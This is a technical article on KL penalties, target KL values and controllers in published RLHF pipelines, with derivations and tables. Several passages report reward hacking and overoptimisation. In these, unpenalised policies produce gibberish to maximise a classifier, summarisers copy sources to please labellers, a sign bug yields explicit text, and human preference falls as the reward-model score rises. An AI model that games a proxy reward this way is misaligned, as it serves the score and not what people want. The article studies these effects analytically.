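# Target KL values and penalty coefficients in published RLHF pipelines

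## What a KL coefficient and a target KL control

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) traces the usual pipeline to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) and divides it into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task to produce the supervised fine-tuned model. Next, they sample pairs of responses from that model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The reward model gives any response a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Most pipelines from 2019 to 2023 used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this phase. Researchers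 call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

The reward model's score only approximates human judgement, and a model trained on that score alone can end up producing text that is far from sensible. Developers therefore penalise the model being trained, called the policy, for moving away from a frozen reference policy, which is usually the supervised model and sometimes the pretrained one. They measure this movement as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They set the strength of the penalty either with a coefficient, β, that stays fixed for the whole run (0.05, for example), or with a target KL (10 nats, for example), which the training code reaches by adjusting β during the run. Most of either setting's effect on the trained model follows from one short formula.

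### Measuring the drift

Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference, x for a prompt and y for a response. The divergence of the policy from the reference on that prompt is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 1 nat the policy's own responses are, in the geometric mean, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference; at 10 nats the factor is about 22,000.

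This average weights responses by the policy's probabilities, which makes the measure asymmetric. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online RLHF textbook, that the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference. Dropping responses raises the divergence much less. A policy that discards half of the reference's responses, by probability, and keeps the other half in their old proportions has a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

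Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples because summing over every possible response is infeasible. In Lambert's procedure, the policy generates a response, and both the policy and the reference model assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word). The code then subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's for each token and adds up the differences. A token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference adds 0.69 nats, while one with 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference subtracts 0.69. The estimate from one response, or even a batch, can therefore be negative, although the true divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy estimator for this reason.

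The sequence KL is the sum over a whole response, as in the definition above. The per-token KL is that sum divided by the number of tokens. A sequence KL of 10 nats is 0.4 nats per token in a 25-token continuation and 0.01 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

RLHF training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

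Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β · ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] from the score of each sampled response and used PPO to maximise the result. β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence, so at β = 0.1, a policy change that adds one nat improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

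Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. The proof starts by dividing J by −β, which turns maximising J into minimising the average of ln(π/ρ) − r/β over the policy's own responses. That average equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − ln Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when its two distributions are equal, so π = π_opt maximises J.

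The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". With a large β it stays close to the reference, and with a small β it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

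The reward enters the formula only through r/β, so multiplying every score and β by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt also leaves it unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs the constant; Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. The reward therefore affects the policy only through differences between scores for the same prompt, divided by β. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

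The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which does not set the variance of the scores. The same β may therefore give penalties of different strength in the two papers.

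### A worked example

Take a reference model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives formulas for rewards of this kind. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone before rescaling, so its accuracy is

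μ = 0.1 · exp(1/β) / [ 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(1/β) ]

and its divergence from the reference is

μ · ln(μ / 0.1) + (1 − μ) · ln[ (1 − μ) / 0.9 ]

At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.39, so the policy's accuracy is 0.739 / 1.639, or 45%, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.41 nats. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, the accuracy is more than 99.9%, and the KL divergence is 2.30 nats.

| β | Multiplier on correct answers | Accuracy of the optimal policy | Divergence (nats) |
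|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | practically 100% | 2.303 |

Lowering β below 0.1 hardly changes the optimal policy. Going from 0.1 to 0.001 adds less than 0.005 nats of divergence. Once every answer is correct, each correct answer is ten times as probable as before, so the divergence is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, and the optimal policy cannot exceed that however small β is.

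The ceiling on KL depends on the reference model's accuracy. It is 0.69 nats for a model that starts at 50% and 4.6 nats for one that starts at 1%. The β needed for a given result also depends on the starting accuracy. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy requires β = 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and β = 0.45 for one that starts at 50%, while a model already at 90% needs no change. He suggests that developers choose a target accuracy and calculate β from it, which requires first estimating the reference model's accuracy.

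The ceiling also applies only to the optimal policy, and training can produce policies that exceed it. Suppose one particular correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference. A policy that always gives this answer is also 100% accurate, but its divergence is 9.2 nats. At β = 0.001, the extra 6.9 nats lower the objective by only 0.007, so the penalty does little to discourage that policy.

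A reward model's score has no maximum at which all good responses tie, so as β falls, the optimal policy keeps shifting towards whatever scores a little higher. If the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy's mean score is higher by 1/β and its divergence from the reference is 1/(2β²). That is 2 nats at β = 0.5, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at β = 0.01. Real scores do not follow a normal distribution that far out, and real runs stop much earlier, but nothing in the objective keeps the divergence to two or three nats. Ziegler and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used a sentiment classifier's log-odds, which are unbounded, as the reward. The reward kept rising with the divergence, beyond the range where it was practical to estimate the optimum by sampling, and the text became less natural.

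### What the early papers wanted from the penalty

A reason for the KL penalty that recurs in all the early accounts is that the reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like those it was trained to compare. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues wanted outputs that were not too different from those in the reward model's training data, and Rafailov and colleagues repeated the point three years later.

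Whether a KL penalty can do this job depends on how the reward model errs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are light-tailed (very large ones are extremely rare), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily good by the true standard. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the model they started from. Moving a small share ε of the policy's probability onto responses that had total probability p under the reference adds roughly ε · ln(ε/p) nats of KL divergence. With heavy tails, the score grows faster than ln(1/p) as responses become rarer, so a policy can gain a very high average score with almost no divergence, and no positive β prevents this. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed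 error, but this may not hold for later sources of reward.

The penalty's other common purpose is to keep responses diverse. Both OpenAI papers describe it as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the exact relation, in which the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its responses under the reference. Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. That would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not remove this reason for the penalty.

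A small β preserves somewhat less diversity than the early papers suggested. Under the formula, two responses with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference, so a correct answer that was rare among the correct answers stays rare among them. A small β also greatly magnifies even slight differences in score. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They identify weak regularisation with equal verifiable rewards (rewards based on a check, such as whether the answer is correct) as a common setting in which this happens.

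Dymetman adds a second cause, the limits of what a given model can represent. In his toy experiment, a three-token sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy's last token could depend only on the middle one, so the policy could not reproduce the ideal distribution over the nine correct sequences. It put 97% of its probability on three of them at β = 0.2 and on only one at β = 0.1. He presents this as an illustration of a tendency, and a model with 27 possible outputs can't establish how strong that tendency is in a large model.

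In their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty on divergence from the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic, while people judged only its style. The penalty was therefore part of the definition of a good response, and a sensible β depended on how much coherence they were willing to give up for style.

### Fixing the coefficient or fixing the divergence

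A developer who fixes β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence but learns the final divergence only after the run. That divergence depends on the scale of the reward, the reference, the prompts and the length of training. It also varies by chance. Ziegler and colleagues reported that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. After two million sampled continuations, their policies were still well short of the best reward achievable at their divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The formula for the optimal policy describes what training moves toward, so a short run with a tiny β may finish close to the reference because it stopped early.

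To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL in some experiments and let β vary. A controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, so the value of β was a result of the run.

At the optimum, a fixed coefficient β and a KL target are interchangeable for any divergence that the optimal policy can reach. In the 10% example, a target of 1 nat and a fixed β of 0.33 both lead to 69% accuracy. If the developer doubles the reward for a correct answer, the target still gives 69% and the controller settles at a β of 0.67, while the fixed β of 0.33 now gives 98% accuracy at about 2.15 nats. A target can also be too high: perfect accuracy in this example requires only 2.303 nats, so with a target of 6 nats the controller will keep lowering β even though further divergence cannot raise the reward.

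## The first divergence targets, 2017 to 2019

Researchers penalised models for diverging from a frozen copy of themselves before RLHF was applied to large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used such a penalty to train small networks that generate melodies and molecules. Its objective comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from a given starting policy. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty in 2019 and added a target divergence, in nats, along with a rule for reaching it. The rule resembles one in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, but PPO's target limits a different quantity.

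### Coefficients without a target

For the melodies, Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in a corpus of 30,000 songs. They froze one copy as the reference policy and trained another copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules from a textbook on melodic composition. The objective was

E[ r ] / c − KL(π ‖ ρ)

Multiplying this by c gives the objective from the previous section, so c is the same as the KL coefficient β. The value of c was 0.5 for melodies and 2.85 for molecules, which the network generated as strings of chemical symbols.

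The researchers chose both values of c by looking at the output. A larger c kept the melodies closer to the training songs, but the researchers thought the melodies sounded better at c = 0.5. At c = 2.85, the network produced more valid molecules with good scores, and the samples were still diverse. The paper sets no target for the divergence in either experiment.

The value c = 0.5 means little without the reward scale. The policy lost 100 points for each excessively repeated note and gained 3 for a melody with a single highest or lowest note. Dividing by c converts these into 200 nats and 6 nats. Repeated notes fell from 63% of all notes to almost none. The share of melodies with a single highest note fell slightly, from 65% to between 56% and 59% in the two best versions, and Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to the small reward. Training also discounted the future,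 halving the weight of rewards and penalties with each later note, so c = 0.5 is not exactly equivalent to β = 0.5 on a whole sequence.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots. It used a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots, and rewarded asking questions as well as signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer chats. Without the penalty, the divergence from the pretrained model rose quickly and kept rising. The bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Human raters gave them totals of 14.0 to 14.7 over five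 seven-point scales, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for the bots trained without it.

These bots also drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues thought their rewards left out part of what makes a conversation good, and a penalty on drift cannot make up for that. The main text of the dialogue paper states the objective but gives no value for c.

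### PPO's penalty on a single update

PPO alternates between generating a batch of samples with the current policy and making several passes of gradient ascent over that batch. The batch gives reliable estimates only for policies close to the one that produced it, and large updates often badly degrade the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) proposed two ways of keeping each update small. One is clipping, which removes any incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. The other is a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update.

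They adjusted this β with a simple rule. After each update they measured the divergence d, averaged over the situations in the batch, and compared it with a chosen value d_targ:

- if d < d_targ / 1.5, halve β;
- if d > 1.5 · d_targ, double β;
- otherwise, leave β alone.

The new β applied to the next update. Schulman and colleagues adjusted β because a single value rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, as conditions change while the policy learns. They picked the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results depended little on them. The starting value of β also mattered little, because the rule soon corrected it.

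The paper tests per-update KL targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The three targets scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. Fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72, so the adaptive rule's main benefit was avoiding a search for β. Clipping scored highest, at 0.82, and training with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) later showed that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample, so both methods limit the distance between successive policies.

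Neither device limits how far the policy moves over a whole run. Suppose a policy outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution with fixed variance, and each update shifts the mean enough to produce a divergence of 0.01 nats. The divergence grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved, so after 100 updates in the same direction, the divergence from the starting policy is 100 nats, even though every update met the target. If the updates had gone in random directions, the expected divergence would be about 1 nat.

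An RLHF run with PPO restrains both the size of each update and the total drift from the reference policy. "Target KL" in a training configuration can refer to either. PPO's targets of 0.003 to 0.03 apply to each update, while the 2019 targets of 6 to 10 nats apply to total drift, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which training was stricter.

### Targets of 6, 8 and 10 nats

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In two of their tasks, the model continued excerpts from novels in either a positive, happy style or a vividly descriptive one. They first fine-tuned the model on a corpus of books and used the result, at a lower sampling temperature, as the reference. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the policy added 24 more. They set a target KL of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness.

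They also ran a controlled version of the sentiment task on a smaller model of 124 million parameters, with a target of 8 nats. A classifier trained on Amazon product reviews replaced the human judges, so the true reward was known. They used this setup to find out how many comparisons a reward model needs. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgements, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. Because every run had the same 8-nat target, a higher score could not come simply from a policy drifting further.

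The two summarisation tasks used a fixed KL penalty coefficient, β, and no KL target. β was 0.1 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.03 for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens.

| Task | Parameters | Setting | Response length (tokens) | Target per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 774M | target of 6 nats | 24 | 0.25 |
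| Sentiment, human judges | 774M | target of 10 nats | 24 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment, simulated judges | 124M | target of 8 nats | 24 | 0.33 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 774M | β = 0.1 | up to 75 | none |
| TL;DR summaries | 774M | β = 0.03 | up to 75 | none |

All three targets are sequence KLs, summed over the 24 tokens. A KL of 6 nats is 0.25 nats per token, which means that each token the policy writes is, in the geometric mean, 1.28 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. At 10 nats, or 0.42 per token, the factor is 1.52. These factors multiply over the continuation, so the total departure is large for a sentence or two of text. A policy would be 6 nats from the reference if it kept only continuations that made up 1/403 of the reference's probability, and 10 nats away if it kept only 1/22,000.

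With a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the trained policy to the reference for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Policies trained with 20,000 comparisons at best roughly tied with those trained with 5,000. Each task used only one KL target, so these results cannot show whether that target (6 or 10 nats) was a good choice.

### How the controller works

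Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which made runs with different random seeds comparable, consists of two equations. The first computes the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction:

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t ‖ ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

The second changes β in proportion to that error:

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + K · e_t), with K = 0.1

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 12, the raw error is (12 − 6)/6 = 1, which the clip reduces to 0.2. β is then multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. If the divergence stays above 7.2 nats, β grows by 2% at every update and doubles in about 35 updates. The changes are smaller near the target, where a divergence of 6.6 nats raises β by 1%. β falls when the divergence is below the target, and halves in about 34 updates if the divergence stays below 4.8 nats.

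This controller changes β far more slowly than PPO's rule, which can double it in a single update, but still quickly compared with the length of a run. The style tasks used two million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes once per batch, doubling it takes less than 2% of the run.

The policy starts identical to the reference, with a divergence of zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence passes 80% of the target. If the policy responds slowly, β can drop too far and the divergence can overshoot the target before β recovers.

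The controller changes β by a percentage, so it works the same way whether the right value is 0.01 or 10, and a developer can use it without knowing the scale of the reward.

A rough calculation shows how differently the style and summarisation tasks were set up. By the previous section's formula for normally distributed scores, 1/(2β²), a divergence of 6 nats corresponds to β = 0.29 and one of 10 nats to β = 0.22. The summarisation coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 correspond to 50 nats and about 556 nats. Real runs do not diverge that far. Ziegler and colleagues published neither the final divergence of the summarisation runs nor the β at which the controller settled in the style runs, so their results provide no direct way to convert a coefficient into a divergence.

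### Why 6 and 10?

Neither the paper nor its appendices explain why the target was 6 nats for one task and 10 for the other. Ziegler and colleagues varied the number of human labels in these tasks and compared the resulting policies, but they did not publish human ratings at different targets.

The closest they came to such a test was a plot of reward against divergence for the small model with simulated judges, which compared PPO's results with the best reward possible at each divergence. They estimated the best reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy. The number of samples this requires grows quickly with divergence. If the optimal policy consists of the best one in 3,000 continuations, a divergence of about 8 nats, thousands of samples per prompt yield only a few useful ones.

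The reward rose with the divergence throughout, so the curve didn't show which target was best. The classifier did not measure how natural the text was, so someone had to read the samples and decide how much drift was acceptable. Jaques and colleagues had chosen the coefficient for their melodies in much the same way.

The plot also provides little evidence about overoptimization. The classifier was the true objective in this experiment, so its score could not differ from the judgement it was supposed to predict. A reward model trained on human comparisons can mispredict human judgement, so a similar plot for one would need fresh human ratings at each divergence.

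### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from two policies trained on the simulated sentiment reward without a KL penalty. Both reached a mean score of about +8, which corresponds to a classifier probability of 99.97% that a text is positive, and both produced gibberish. The first gave the same string of repeated words and exclamation marks for every prompt shown. The second had an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats, which forced it to vary its output, but its continuations recombined a small stock of words and phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

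The second policy helps to separate the KL penalty's two components, an entropy bonus and a reward for text that is probable under the reference. The entropy bonus added only variety, and the text was still meaningless. *Sequence Tutor* reports roughly the opposite experiment, in which one version of the melody model had a reward for notes that were probable under the frozen network but no entropy term. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of a version with the full penalty. The comparison is loose, because the researchers generated melodies by random sampling, which restored some variety. Still, in both papers the reference's probabilities, rather than the entropy term, kept the output recognisable as language or music.

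A programming error showed that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still learn the wrong behaviour. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but with both reversed, the policy optimized for negative sentiment while remaining close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

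The summarisation runs had a milder form of the same limitation. The policies trained with reinforcement learning alone copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries, and 71% in their Reddit summaries, word for word from the source. Judges still preferred these summaries to the human-written references in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

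The penalty did little to prevent this because the reference model already copied some of the time, and strengthening an existing behaviour adds little to the penalty. The reference model began 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and the trained policy began 77.6% that way. This increase requires a divergence of at least 1.25 nats. At β = 0.1, that divergence gives a penalty of 0.125 points of reward, an eighth of the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on the reference model's own summaries. Copying whole sentences throughout incurs a larger penalty.

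### The controller in later work

OpenAI's next summarisation project (Stiennon et al., 2020) went back to a fixed coefficient. Divergence targets have still continued to appear in papers, often without the information needed to interpret them.

In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to write longer and better organised medical explanations. They used the open-source TRL library's implementation of PPO and reported an initial KL coefficient of 0.5 and a "target KL divergence" of 3.0. This pairing suggests a controller like that of 2019, but they don't describe one, and they don't give a unit or a reason for the target.

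The figure of 3.0 could mean very different things. If it is a sequence KL in nats, it amounts to 0.015 nats per token for a response of the maximum 200 tokens, about a seventeenth of the strictest per-token figure in Ziegler and colleagues' work. If it is a per-token KL, the total for such a response could reach 600 nats, which is hardly a restriction. It could also be a limit on a single update, as in the original PPO paper.

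On the first reading, the target may never have mattered. The reward was a formula based on length, variety of words and punctuation, and its average rose from near the minimum of 0.01 to about 0.5. While β is 0.5, a gain of that size offsets the penalty on at most one nat of divergence, so a policy that drifted 3 nats would have scored worse on the penalised objective than the starting model. The controller would have had to lower β considerably before a divergence of 3 nats became worthwhile. It had little time to do so, because the run had only 170 to 180 updates on four prompts each, or about 700 prompts.

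A second recent example, *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025), used a KL target one hundred times smaller, 0.03. It trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters to analyse and write scientific arguments, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Its rule multiplies β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% above the target, divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

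This method is closer to PPO's rule than to Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 controller, although its stated aims, preventing reward hacking and keeping responses diverse, are those of a penalty on total drift. It also limits β to between 0.02 and 0.15. Five consecutive increases are enough to cross that range, whereas the 2019 controller would need about 100. Once β reaches either limit, it acts as a fixed coefficient, and the divergence can settle far from the target.

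Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona do not state the unit of the 0.03 either. In one comparison with the smaller model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 19.5% to 51.5% on a task of classifying authors' replies to reviewers. If the model's test answers were random samples from the policy, that change requires a sequence KL of at least 0.25 nats on that task, about eight times the target. In that case, either the 0.03 is an average per token, or β was stuck at its upper limit and the controller missed its target. An average of 0.03 nats per token would allow 6 nats over a 200-token response, the same total that Ziegler and colleagues had allowed for 24 tokens.

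## Summarization in 2020: fixed coefficients with the resulting divergence reported

Papers that give a KL coefficient rarely give the resulting divergence, but OpenAI's second summarisation project reported both. Stiennon and colleagues fixed β for each run and published the final divergence of six policies. They also asked people to judge policies trained with a range of coefficients, including one whose KL divergence from its supervised model was about 250 nats.

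The models were in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and their task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in fewer than 48 tokens. The two main PPO runs each lasted one million summaries. Training did not discount later rewards, so β has the same meaning as in the objective J.

The difference between two summaries' reward scores estimates the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. At β = 0.05, each nat of divergence therefore lowers the reward by 0.05 in log-odds, the difference between a 50% and a 51.2% chance of winning a comparison. Twenty nats lower it by 1, the difference between 50% and 73%. Ziegler and colleagues' coefficients applied to rescaled scores, so they are not in log-odds.

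### Six policies

| β | Policy size | Reward model | Starting model | KL from starting model (nats) | Total penalty (β × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3B | rm1 (1.3B) | sup3 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 1.3B | rm3 (1.3B) | sup4 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 1.3B | rm3 (1.3B) | sup4 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 1.3B | rm3 (1.3B) | sup4 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 1.3B | rm4 (1.3B) | sup4 | 18.0 | 0.90 |
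| 0.05 | 6.7B | rm4_6b (6.7B) | sup4_6b | 14.0 | 0.70 |

The labels come from Stiennon and colleagues, who retrained their reward model as they collected more human comparisons. They trained rm1 on about 11,000 comparisons, rm3 on about 47,000 and the final version, rm4, on about 65,000. The last two rows show the policies used for the paper's main results.

Only the three rm3 rows share both a reward model and a starting model. Among them, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy's divergence is s²/(2β²). Lowering β from 0.07 to 0.05 should therefore multiply the divergence by 1.96, close to the measured 2.02. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.07 should multiply the divergence by 2.04, but the measured ratio was 2.47.

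The formula is much less accurate at predicting the absolute KL. With a standard deviation of 1, it predicts 200 nats at β = 0.05, more than ten times the measured figure. Scores for different summaries of the same post may have varied by only about 0.3, or the runs may have stopped well short of the optimum. Three runs are too few to distinguish these explanations, but they show that a seemingly small change in β can make a large difference to the KL.

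The 0.35 row does not fit the same curve as the rm3 runs. Extrapolating from those runs by the inverse-square rule gives about 0.3 nats at β = 0.35, but the measured divergence was six times that. The 0.35 run used a different reward model and a different starting model, and either could account for the gap. Reading the whole table as one series would wrongly suggest that cutting β from 0.35 to 0.10 has little effect.

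The three runs with a coefficient of 0.05 ended at 19.0, 18.0 and 14.0 nats. Replacing rm3 with rm4 coincided with a one-nat change, which could easily be chance, given how much Ziegler and colleagues' runs varied with the random seed. The 6.7B policy stayed closer to its starting model, but it also had a larger reward model, less than half the learning rate (7 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵) and half the batch size.

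The final 6.7B policy was nevertheless better than the final 1.3B one. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length, compared with 61% for the 1.3B policy. A larger divergence therefore need not mean a larger improvement when comparing different models.

A KL of 14 to 19 nats is 0.29 to 0.40 nats per token for a summary of the maximum 48 tokens, and somewhat more for shorter summaries. The 2019 style tasks had targets of 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. A fixed coefficient of 0.05 thus led to about the same drift per token as Ziegler and colleagues had targeted directly, although neither paper presents this as a goal.

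These divergences describe random samples from each policy. For the final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues generated each summary by always taking the most probable next token, because this gave better summaries. Labellers therefore judged text from a narrower distribution than the one whose divergence appears in the table.

### Best-of-N sampling

Stiennon and colleagues also had a way of improving summaries without reinforcement learning. They drew N summaries of a post from the supervised model at a sampling temperature of 0.7, scored them all with the reward model and kept the best. The divergence of this best-of-N policy from the model it samples has an exact formula:

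KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, let u be the fraction of the model's summaries that score lower than a given one. For a single random summary, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the density of u is N · u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 summaries must all score lower. This density is also the ratio of the summary's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the model. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under best-of-N, ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u], which equals ln N − (N − 1)/N because E[ln u] = −1/N. The derivation assumes no two summaries tie. If the model often produces the same summary twice, the true divergence is lower.

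| N | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |

Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats, so reaching the 18 nats of the final 1.3B PPO policy would take about 180 million summaries per post.

Stiennon and colleagues found that PPO policies were further from the supervised model than best-of-N policies with the same average reward, although labellers judged the two similar in quality. The PPO policy is therefore not equivalent to the best of 180 million samples.

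The data for the final reward model suggest roughly how much more KL PPO used than best-of-N. Labellers compared best-of-8 summaries with those from the β = 0.10 policy, best-of-64 with β = 0.07, and best-of-512 with β = 0.05. The paper does not explain these pairings. If the researchers were matching policies of similar strength, PPO used 3.2, 2.9 and 3.7 times as many nats as best-of-N.

A likely reason is that best-of-N changes a summary's probability only according to its score. A PPO update to the network's weights that raises the score can also make one phrasing more likely than another that scores equally well. Such side effects increase divergence but not reward, and a penalty of 0.05 points per nat discourages them only weakly.

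A divergence limit therefore does not carry over between best-of-N sampling and PPO. Choosing the best of 400 samples produces a divergence of about 5 nats, whereas the most tightly restrained of the three PPO policies trained against rm3 had a divergence of 3.8 nats. Best-of-N experiments also cannot show what happens at 15 or 20 nats, because no practical N produces that much divergence.

The safe distance from the supervised model depends on the reward. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-N with up to 2,048 samples against three of their reward models and against ROUGE, a standard metric that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they optimized ROUGE than when they optimized any of the reward models. All of these policies were within 6.6 nats of the supervised model, so a divergence that still improved quality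 with a learned reward was already too large with ROUGE.

### Training past the peak

To test how far PPO could optimise against rm3, the researchers trained policies with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so people liked the policies with higher predicted quality less. This is called overoptimisation, and OpenAI researchers fitted formulas to such curves two years later.

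Stiennon and colleagues show the turning point in a plot without giving a number. Their final 1.3B policy still beat the human-written summaries at a KL divergence of 18 nats, but it was trained against rm4, so this result does not show where the peak is for rm3.

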